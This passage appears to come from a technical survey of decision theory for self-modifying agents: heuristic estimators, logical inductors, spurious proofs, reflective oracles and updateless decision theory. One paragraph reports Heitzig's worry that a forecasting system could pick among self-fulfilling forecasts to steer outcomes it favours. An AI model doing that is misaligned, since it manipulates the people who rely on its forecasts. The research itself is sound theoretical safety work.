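Conditional probabilities can make sense even when the condition is false. If M is false for some question but quick programs can't easily detect this, optimal estimators still give nearly the same probability of L given M, on average. An agent could therefore suppose that a remote digit of pi is odd, when it is even, without drawing an unrelated conclusion, such as that it will receive a billion dollars.

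Optimal estimators don't always exist. Kosoy proves that every problem has one if programs may use advice of logarithmic length, but for each question size, the proof uses the best short program as the advice. Finding that program may take a huge computation, or be impossible. The proof also guarantees only that the excess error is small on a kind of average over time limits.

A more practical result covers problems for which the agent can generate practice questions with answers that are right on average. The estimator runs every program up to a certain length on the practice questions, picks the one with the lowest squared error and applies it to the real question. In Kosoy's construction, a length limit of 20 bits requires 160,000 practice questions and about 340 billion runs. An agent could make practice rewrites by planting bugs in good code, or by making changes it has proved harmless.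 But the practice rewrites have to resemble the real ones, and planted bugs may be easier to spot than bugs the agent doesn't know about.

Some problems have no optimal estimator among programs without advice. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer. A program given that answer as one bit of advice has an error of 0. Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal among programs without advice also does as well, up to a small error, as any program with a fixed number of bits of advice. An optimal estimator for this problem would therefore have to be almost perfect, but for some problems of this kind, no quick program is that accurate.

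### Starting from independence

Suppose the new planning routine has a main part and a backup, and returns a bad plan only if both fail. The main part fails on 10 per cent of inputs and the backup on 20 per cent. These figures prove only that both fail on somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent of inputs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a default guess. If the agent knows nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, it should estimate

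$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

For the routine, that gives 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. Suppose someone then points out that the backup fails on half of the inputs where the main part fails, because both use the same map. The estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. If the rewrite gains 1 unit for each good plan and loses 30 for each bad one, its expected value per input falls from 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 to 0.95 − 1.50 = −0.55. The argument should therefore change the agent's decision from accepting the rewrite to refusing it.

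Mathematicians often reason this way, assuming independence and then correcting for known dependencies. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. The known corrections raise this by about 30 per cent. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. The same assumption of independence predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of the two numbers is always even.

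Christiano and colleagues emphasise that the probabilities don't include the chance of such a discovery. Their estimates for Fermat's last theorem show how much this can matter. For fourth powers, the default gives a 2.8 per cent chance that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3 per cent, and allowing for three correlations in turn changes it to 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2 per cent. For cubes, the default probability of a solution is 1. But a careful analysis shows that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and since there are no small ones, the probability drops to 0.

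A heuristic estimator would turn this kind of reasoning into a program. It takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). A proof checker gives no verdict until it has a proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always returns a number. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
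- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If X is provably at least 0, some argument ensures that the estimate is at least 0, whatever other arguments the estimator sees.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

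They knew of no estimator with all six. The midpoint between the best proved bounds is an obvious candidate, but it fails the second. If nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no facts A and B, the midpoint rule gives 1/2 to each of the four combinations, so their probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

Another candidate method goes through a program step by step and treats the inputs to each step as independent. Christiano and colleagues try it on a small circuit that returns 1 when two intermediate values differ. The method gives each value a 3/8 chance of being 1, so it estimates the chance that they differ as 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 30/64. But the two values depend on a shared input, and the circuit returns 1 for only two of its eight possible inputs, a fraction of 16/64.

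The estimator could keep track of correlations between pairs of values, but then it needs a default for three at once. One natural choice sets the three-way cumulant, a measure of how far three quantities vary together beyond what their pairs explain, to zero. For events A, B and C this gives

$$P(ABC) = P(A)P(BC) + P(B)P(AC) + P(C)P(AB) - 2\,P(A)P(B)P(C).$$

Suppose three parts of a routine each fail on 20 per cent of inputs, and an argument shows that no two ever fail together. The formula then gives the chance that all three fail as −2 × 0.2³, or −1.6 per cent. Christiano and colleagues reject their own cumulant-based estimator because it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

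A valid argument could make even a perfect estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the old estimate was closer. Someone who wants a rewrite to go ahead could present only the arguments for it. It is also unclear how to define a spurious argument, so Christiano and colleagues suggest testing estimators on informal arguments whose conclusions almost nobody expects to change. A good estimator's estimates should match those conclusions, even after an adversary adds misleading arguments.

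*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles Kosoy's condition on S, but Kosoy's applies to errors across a class of questions.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center can now estimate the average output of a wide neural network with random weights more efficiently than by testing it on sampled inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, which doesn't run the network on any inputs. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the averages, covariances and higher cumulants of the network's internal values.

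For a network of fixed depth with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The best new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε is at most about 1/n. The proof assumes that the activation functions, the non-linear functions applied after each layer, are polynomials. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, Wu and colleagues beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the estimated event became rarer. This would help an agent judge a rewrite of itself that has a disastrous but very rare failure, which random tests will probably miss.

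Assuming independence is a good starting point for these networks because two units in a wide, random layer are almost uncorrelated, with a typical covariance of about 1/√n. An agent can't assume independence in a trained network or a planning routine, because their parts may well share a weakness.

### Following advice that keeps its promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with decisions directly. In each round t, an agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also estimates that reward in advance, and this estimate, e_t, is the only one it has to make. A hypothesis is any program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward h_t for taking it.

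A bounded rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

The other concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects to get. If a hypothesis does this in infinitely many rounds, the agent needs evidence against it. It must have a set M of rounds in which it took the recommended option, and the hypothesis's record on those rounds,

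$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t - h_t),$$

must go to minus infinity over the rounds T in which the agent turns down the higher promise.

The earlier rewrite example shows how the conditions work together. With the payoffs of 10, 0 and −15 rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, accepting yields 1 if F is true and 0 if it is false, and keeping the present program yields 0.6. Suppose the agent faces an endless series of such rewrites, 70 per cent of which succeed, with no pattern that it can compute. A hypothesis that recommends accepting and promises 0.69 yields more than that on average, so the agent can't build up a record of it falling short. The agent's own estimate must therefore be at least 0.69 in all but finitely many rounds. Because the agent can't overestimate in the long run, its actual payoff must also average at least 0.69, which requires accepting nearly all the rewrites.

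The agent never needed a probability for F, or for any lemma that might help prove it. It only needed to find out whether following advice to accept earned as much as promised. A hypothesis may use estimates of logical facts, but it can also use a crude rule such as "accept changes to sorting code and refuse the rest". The agent also doesn't have to make its beliefs about related facts consistent, as long as its choices earn enough.

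The main theorem is that a program can meet both conditions. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs only slightly more, g(t)q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes. The agent in the proof runs an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example 1/(t·i²) in round t for the ith on the list. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is shut out permanently, but the total allowance paid per round tends to zero.

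Suppose that in round 1,000 the first hypothesis on the list has 1 unit of money and promises 0.9, though its advice earns only 0.4. A second hypothesis promises 0.6 and earns 0.6. The first wins the auction, which leaves it with about 0.5, and it can't outbid the second again until its allowance lifts its money above 0.6, around round 1,105. After that, it loses about 0.2 with each win, and the round number must grow by about 22 per cent before the allowance makes up the loss. The agent therefore tests the bad advice about every 220 rounds at first, and about every 22,000 rounds by round 100,000.

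The auction compares each reward with the reward the hypothesis predicted for that particular problem. Average rewards could be misleading, because if the agent tried its best hypothesis mainly on hard problems and a worse one on easy problems, the worse one could have the higher average.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two guarantees for an agent that covers every efficiently computable hypothesis. If a quick program can always find an option with a reward of at least L_t, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of L_t. If the options' rewards look random to the agent but a quick program can compute their mean, the same guarantee holds with L_t replaced by that mean.

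### A rewrite that happens once

An agent that learns this way can gather evidence against a hypothesis that recommends a certain kind of rewrite only by accepting some of those rewrites, and one of them might destroy its ability to learn. Oesterheld and colleagues also have the agent maximise only the current round's reward, but most of the benefit or harm from a rewrite comes later. Their guarantees allow any finite number of bad choices. They say no theory could show how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem, so they aim only for good behaviour in the long run.

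Kosoy's estimator can learn from practice questions without putting a rewrite into effect, but it too needs a class of cases, because for F alone, a program that always answers 1 and a program that always answers 0 are both quick, and one of them has no error. The choice of class can change the decision. If 70 per cent of all rewrites work but only 50 per cent of rewrites to planning routines do, the first figure favours accepting a planning rewrite and the second favours refusing it. An optimal estimator for all rewrites would pick up the difference if planning routines came up often enough. If they are rare, getting them wrong adds little to the average error, so the guarantee may not help. The guarantee also applies only to large k, so it sets no limit on the error for rewrites of one particular size.

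A heuristic estimate is based on the structure of the current rewrite, so it needs no earlier ones. That makes it the most useful of the three for a single decision, though it has the weakest guarantee. The 5 per cent estimate for the planning routine could still be wrong if the argument about the map is mistaken. Sometimes the agent can decide from proved bounds alone. Both parts fail together on at most 10 per cent of inputs, so if a bad plan lost less than 9 units instead of 30, the agent could accept the rewrite however much the failures overlapped.

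An agent that has made many small changes can also check how well its heuristic estimates predicted the results. Christiano and colleagues expect that a system such as a logical inductor would learn to trust heuristic arguments in this way. But this track record is weaker evidence about a rewrite of the code the agent uses to find and weigh those arguments.

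## Uncertainty about the agent's own algorithm

An agent that is considering rewriting its own code may not know what its program will output, how far to rely on its own probabilities, or which of the computations in the world are its own. Even if it has its source code, it still has to work out the output, and reading the code won't show it whether its estimates are reliable or where in the world the code is running.

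### Why a program can't always predict itself

Suppose a routine is meant to predict whether any given program will answer yes or no. Someone can write a program that runs the routine on its own code and then gives the opposite of the predicted answer. On that program, the routine is either wrong or never finishes.

The contrary program needs its own source code. It can't simply contain a copy, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. But it can build one as it runs. Consider this instruction:

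> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who carries it out prints the instruction itself. Programmers call this quining. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that any program can obtain its own code in a similar way and use it in other calculations. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out that two programs can also have each other's code. If they play a game in which one wins by matching the other's move and the other wins by not matching, each might try to predict its opponent's move by running its opponent's code, and both would then run forever.

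A real agent has a deadline, so it can't run forever. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) adapts the argument by treating a program that hasn't answered after T steps as having answered no. Suppose a table has a row for every program and a column for every input, and each entry is that program's answer within T steps. If a general predictor could find any entry within T steps, a contrary program could take the number k, look up the kth program's answer to input k, and reverse it in the same time. The contrary program would itself have a row in the table, say row g, so its answer to input g would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. Any general predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it is predicting.

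This rules out only a predictor that works for every program. A program that always answers yes is easy to predict, and most people know in advance that they would choose $10 over $5. An agent can likewise foresee many of its own choices, and foreseeing them can make it choose badly.

### Choosing between $5 and $10

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program A, and the universe is a program U that returns whatever amount A takes. A knows the code of both. It searches for proofs of statements of the form

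$$(A=5 \rightarrow U=x)\ \wedge\ (A=10 \rightarrow U=y),$$

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The agent might find such a proof, although it looks as if it shouldn't. Let S be the statement "if A takes 5, U is 5, and if A takes 10, U is 0", and suppose that the agent searches for long enough.

1. If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
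2. U is then 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent didn't take the $10. In classical logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

The agent's theory can prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S. So S does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

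The proof contains no mistake. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and this is true only because it takes the $5. Checking proofs more carefully doesn't help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, constructs an agent that checks every proof before acting on it. A malicious proof searcher can still mislead this agent by giving it a valid proof.

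An agent could reject a good rewrite in the same way. It might prove that it will lose 15 if it accepts, and therefore refuse. Because it refuses, the statement would be true even if accepting would have gained it 10.

The agent's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 here, because the ordinary proof that $10 is worth more is very short. But if the universe program is harder to predict, the ordinary proof gets longer while the spurious one stays almost the same length.

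Another remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. If its theory is sound, the agent can then never prove that it won't take a particular action, so the argument about S fails. *Troll Bridge*, a forum post about results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that the rule creates a new problem. In its example, an agent decides whether to cross a bridge that a troll may blow up. Crossing safely has utility 10, being on the bridge when it explodes has utility −10, and staying put has utility 0. The agent gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, except that it crosses at once if it gives crossing probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this exception, and not otherwise.

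Suppose the agent could prove that crossing yields −10. Crossing would then look worse than staying, so the agent could cross only because of the exception, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent therefore stays put, however unlikely it thinks the exception is, and would do so even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. An agent that learns by logical induction may cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing. The post doesn't recommend dropping the chicken rule, because ordinary spurious proofs are much more common than trolls.

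### Acts the agent almost never takes

An agent could instead estimate what it would get on the condition that it takes each bill. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, it has to calculate

$$P(U=10 \mid A=10) = \frac{P(U=10 \text{ and } A=10)}{P(A=10)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

A very small probability is not much better. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.001 to taking the $10. It should also give 0.001 to taking the $10 and receiving $10, but it mistakenly gives 0.0004. Its probability of receiving $10, given that it takes the $10, is then 0.4. If it expects to receive nothing otherwise, it values taking the $10 at only $4. An error of 0.0006 therefore makes it take the $5, so it gets no evidence that would correct the error.

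A logical inductor can make this mistake forever, according to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Its traders can make bets that are void unless the agent takes the $10. A trader with most of the money can bet heavily that taking the $10 would pay nothing. The agent then takes the $5, which voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

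Doubt about the hardware doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do badly in many other ways, so the agent expects a terrible outcome if it turns right, whatever is down that road.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with some small probability ε. It then sometimes takes the $10, and the rich trader loses its bets. In the long run the agent takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. The agent must not be able to tell in advance when it will explore, or it could treat the exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the rest.

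The agent learns from exploration what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action habitually. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability its own logical inductor gave to its taking the $5. It explores in 2 per cent of rounds, choosing each bill with equal probability.

| The agent's habit | Inductor's probability of $5 | Total from the $5 | Total from the $10 |
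|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

Whatever the agent's habit, it finds that taking the $10 pays $5 more. So it learns to take the $10 and usually gets $11, when a habit of taking the $5 would usually have earned $104. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. An interviewer who is an excellent judge of character may not foresee a single random theft, but won't hire someone who steals on purpose.

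Trolls are also a problem for exploration, since crossing at random is not a good reason to cross. *musings on exploration* argues that nearly any agent would face some version of this problem, so it is not a good argument against exploring. That argument is reasonable if the troll blows up the bridge each time the agent explores, but less convincing for an agent that has crossed safely many times on purpose and then stops because of a proof.

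The biggest difficulty for a self-modifying agent is that it would have to accept some rewrites at random, including ones it expects to destroy its ability to learn.

Designers can avoid the problem as Fallenstein and colleagues do, by giving the agent a separate program that takes an action and returns what would happen if that action replaced the agent's output. For the two bills, this program returns 10 when the chosen action is 10, regardless of what the agent will really do. But someone has to write the program, and Demski and Garrabrant object that people find this easy only because they look at the problem from outside and have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. The agent can't observe that separation from inside.

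In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, the agent supposes that its decision procedure has a different output. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, this supposition is mathematically false, and *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under it. The article suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes the $10. Such agents could exist, so this supposition isn't contradictory. But the agent would have to set aside what it knows about its own code while keeping the rest of its knowledge, and it isn't obvious how to separate the two.

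### What an agent can know about its own probabilities

An agent has to know what its probabilities are before it can judge how far to rely on them. Truth raises a similar problem. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own definition of truth, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can still describe its own probabilities. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) argues that little is lost by having these instead of a definition of truth, since most meaningful claims need probabilities anyway.

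The most natural requirement is that a coherent distribution P should be exactly right about itself. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

$$a < P(\phi) < b \iff P\big(\text{“}a < P(\phi) < b\text{”}\big) = 1.$$

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why this is contradictory. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the principle gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(G) is less than 1", which is G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then "P(G) is less than 1" has probability 1, and the principle, read from right to left, implies that P(G) is less than 1.

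Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction:

$$a < P(\phi) < b \implies P\big(\text{“}a < P(\phi) < b\text{”}\big) = 1.$$

P can then be certain of its own values to any number of decimal places, but not always of the exact values. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P gave the sentence more than 0.3, it would be certain that it had done so, and would have to give the sentence 0. If P gave it less than 0.3, it would have to give it 1. So P must give it exactly 0.3. P is certain that this value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but assigns only a 30 per cent probability to the value being slightly below 0.3.

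The proof that such a P exists maps each coherent distribution to the set of distributions that would describe it correctly in this sense. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some distribution belongs to its own set, but the proof gives no way to compute it. P can't be certain of the general statement that it satisfies the principle, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction.

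The principle also does not solve the problem of the two bills. A comment on the announcement gives an example in which G is the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.1", so P(G) is 0.1. One option pays 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true, so its expected value should be 9. The other always pays 5. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, P can still assign G a probability above 50 per cent given that the agent takes the first option, because the principle does not constrain probabilities conditional on an act with probability 0. The first option then looks worse than 5, so the agent takes the 5, as it was certain it would.

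A logical inductor has similar self-knowledge and is computable. Suppose a fast program can list sentences φ_n and bounds a_n and b_n. If the price of φ_n on day n is inside the bounds by at least a small margin, which can shrink to zero over time, then the price of "today's price of φ_n is between a_n and b_n" approaches 1. If the price of φ_n is outside the bounds by that margin, the price of the second sentence approaches 0. For example, if the price of F_n settles at 0.7, the agent becomes nearly certain that today's price is between 0.6 and 0.8. Like the inductor's other guarantees, this one holds only in the long run.

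The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5" refers to its own price, and there is a new version of it for each day. Traders would profit by buying if the price were clearly below 0.5, because the sentence would be true, and by selling if the price were clearly above, because it would be false. The prices therefore approach 0.5 and eventually get so close that no quick trader can predict which side they will fall on. With a threshold of 0.8, they approach 0.8. Once the day is over, anyone who can compute that day's price precisely enough can tell whether the sentence was true.

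An agent that accepts a rewrite whenever its price for F_n is above 0.6 will therefore come to know what it is about to do, unless the price is very close to 0.6. This helps it plan, but it also pushes the probability it assigns to any other action towards zero, which makes its estimates conditional on taking the rejected option unreliable.

The agent can also know its own estimates without knowing whether they are accurate. It has to learn that from how its past reasoning turned out. For example, provability induction also applies to a list of axiom sets that all contain a contradiction, so the agent could learn to distrust rewrites that would make it reason from such axioms.

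Reflective oracles are an idealised answer to the same paradoxes. Given a program M and a number p, such an oracle reports whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. M may itself consult the oracle, so a program could query the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, the oracle has to toss a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. They are not practical, though *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that for some of them a program can make a series of guesses that converges to the right answers.

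### Several beliefs that would all come true

More than one belief can be self-consistent. Suppose two programs are driving towards each other and want to keep to the same side of the road. They can do this by both keeping left or both keeping right. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for each stable outcome of a game like this, there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. A single agent can also have several self-consistent beliefs about what it will do. In *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory*, swordsintoploughshares (2018) points out that an agent using a logical inductor may believe that it will always take the $5, and so take it. If it had believed that it would always take the $10, that belief would also have come true.

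*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) considers a founder who asks a forecasting system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the forecast, and it will affect how much they invest. If the system announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the probability of success becomes the number announced, though the result at 0.8 is unstable. All three forecasts would be accurate, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it favours.

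The proposed solution is to announce a set of probabilities and leave the system no choice about which set. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the system announces the set C. The answer is the smallest set for which

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

This means that if readers narrow the answer down and act on any part of it, the resulting probability is still in the set, and the set contains nothing else. The construction starts with the probability of success if the system gives no answer, and adds the reactions to every set it can form from the numbers so far. (If this never ends, the set may also need the limits that the numbers approach.)

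For simple questions, Heitzig also describes a version that reports an interval. Suppose the startup has a 0.5 chance if the system says nothing, and more optimistic forecasts always improve its chances. Announcing 0.5 would lower the probability, announcing that lower figure would lower it again, and the forecasts would eventually settle at 0.1. The reported interval is 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves out 0.9 even though announcing 0.9 would have made the probability 0.9. Another version has to include every self-consistent number, so its interval would run at least from 0.1 to 0.9.

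This is a sensible precaution for a system that is only supposed to forecast, but an agent deciding about a rewrite has to choose. Suppose the rewrite works only if the agent also reorganises its memory, and the agent puts more effort into this when it expects to succeed. Suppose also that the self-consistent probabilities of success are again 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If success gains 10 and failure loses 15, accepting has an expected value of −12.5, 5 or 7.5 respectively. The agent does best to expect success with probability 0.9 and accept, and that probability is accurate once the agent believes it. The agent can't choose its probability for F in this way, because F is true or false whatever the agent believes.

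To choose this way, an agent needs to find all its self-consistent beliefs and compare them. swordsintoploughshares suggests that functional decision theory does this, but doesn't know how to make a logical inductor do it. If a forecasting routine inside the agent returns just one of the three probabilities, that output in effect determines the agent's decision about the rewrite.

### Finding itself in the world

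An agent could have a complete description of the world and still not know which part of it is itself. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent with separate records of what it knows by introspection and what the universe might be like. It needs a "bridging hypothesis" to connect the two, such as that what it sees is the data in a particular memory chip. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, what the agent knows about itself fits both equally well. Each robot then has to decide whether to reason as if it were choosing for both.

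A rewrite makes this harder because it changes what the agent has to find. Suppose the agent identifies itself by its present source code π and predicts its future by working out what π will output. The function π is still well defined after the agent deletes the code, so the prediction is the same whether or not the agent accepts the rewrite. But after an accepted rewrite, the new program π′ controls the machine. The agent would therefore take into account neither the gain of 10 from a good rewrite nor the loss of 15 from a bad one, and would be as indifferent to changes in its own program as the "ignorant" agents that Everitt and colleagues described.

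The agent could instead identify itself as whatever program is running on a certain computer. This description still applies after the agent rewrites its code, but not if its successor moves to another computer. It would also wrongly include an intruder's program running on the original computer.

A better description follows the chain of rewrites. Let A₁ be the present program, and let Aₙ₊₁ be whatever program Aₙ leaves in charge after it has acted. The agent's nth action is then

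$$a_n = A_n(h_n),$$

where h_n is what it has observed by then. If the agent keeps its present program, A₂ is π. If it accepts the rewrite, A₂ is π′. The description "whatever Aₙ does" is the same in both cases, but it refers to different programs with different consequences, so the agent can compare them. It still doesn't cover everything. If a rewrite creates two successors, the chain splits, and the agent has to decide whether to count one of them or both.

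The agent also needs to keep a record of its past actions. A logical inductor's traders can bet usefully on the agent's situation only if they can write down sentences about it. These sentences may mention past actions, which the traders may be too slow to recompute. If a successor deletes the early part of the record to save space, it can only assume that its predecessors did what programs like them normally do. If they did something unusual, the successor will misjudge its own situation. The present agent can foresee this before it accepts the rewrite.

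## Choosing between earlier and later beliefs about logic

An agent may learn a logical fact and then act in a way it would earlier have paid to prevent. Suppose a very reliable predictor is about to compute a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor will ask the agent for $10. If the digit is odd, it will give the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 had the digit been even. The agent knows these rules but hasn't computed the digit, so it gives each parity a probability of 0.5.

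At this point, a commitment to pay is worth

$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45.$$

If the agent makes no commitment and computes that the digit is even, it can no longer get the $100. Paying looks like a $10 loss, so it refuses. The predictor can foresee this refusal, so the agent would have received nothing for an odd digit either. Its expected value is therefore 0. If, before computing the digit, it could rewrite itself into a program that pays, it should be willing to spend up to $45 on the change.

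Vladimir Nesov described this problem in 2009, with a coin in place of the digit, and called it counterfactual mugging. The logical version is stranger because the case in which the agent gets $100 is contradictory if the digit is even, whereas a coin that landed heads could still have landed tails. According to the forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a programmer who is unsure of the digit would want to write a program that pays even after it has proved the digit even. But once the program has the proof, it is in effect paying because of a mathematical fact as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

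Settling F could never make the agent worse off, apart from the computation it required. Here, information does harm because someone else's payment depends on how the agent would react to it. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* explains the conflict as a change in what the agent in effect cares about. Before the agent knows the digit, it weighs a gain in the odd case against a loss in the even case. Afterwards, it gives the odd case no weight, so it ranks the same policies differently even though its utility function is the same. Keeping the utility function fixed, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do, therefore doesn't remove the agent's motive to rewrite itself.

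*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that knows whether a bit is 0 or 1 and can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided that a predictor who can't see the bit expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent that decides after seeing the bit always takes the $10, because there is no reward to win if the bit is 0, and if it is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if it were 0. Taking the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 would raise the average from $10 to $57.50. Few agents will meet a predictor like this, but milder versions of the problem are common, such as when people keep secrets. Someone who refuses to answer questions only when they have something to hide gives themselves away, so they may do better to refuse at other times too, even if this annoys people.

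### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Its rule is to choose what one would have wanted to commit to before learning one's present information. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, the first version, UDT 1.0, picks an action for each observation o separately:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a \in A_o} \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big).$$

A_o is the set of actions available after o, u is utility, and π* is the agent's own policy. The agent evaluates actions using its prior p, its probabilities before it observed anything. An ordinary agent would instead use probabilities updated on o.

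In the mugging, o is the request for $10. Under p, the digit is as likely to be odd as even, and the agent's paying is strong evidence that the predictor expected it to pay. Paying therefore scores 45 and refusing scores 0, so the agent pays, without needing to spend anything on a rewrite first.

UDT 1.0 can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected value of pressing red is $5q and that of pressing green is $10(1 − q). It will press red whenever q is above 2/3, and if q is above 2/3 on both occasions, it gets $5 instead of $10.

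Dai corrected this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big).$$

There are four policies for the two buttons, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, so the agent presses green both times. The disadvantage is that the number of policies grows very fast, and two actions with 30 possible observations give more than a billion. Under suitable assumptions, neither version ever strictly prefers to rewrite itself, which is the main reason to want something similar for logical facts.

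### Why logical facts are harder

UDT needs a prior and a set of observations. For a coin, both are easy to specify. For a digit of pi, the natural prior is whatever the agent believed before it had thought much, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. If its price for "the digit is even" was 0.95 on the first day, then by that day's beliefs a commitment to pay was worth 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, and an updateless agent would refuse because of an arbitrary price.

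Bad early beliefs can also lead to bad decisions when no predictor is involved. An updateless agent can still respond to what it learns, since its policy can be to accept the rewrite if it finds a proof of F. But it judges that policy by its prior. If the proof checker's verdicts are unrelated to the truth under that prior, finding a proof won't make the rewrite look any better. The agent can't correct this mistake, however well the checker later performs, unless its prior allowed for learning from the checker's record.

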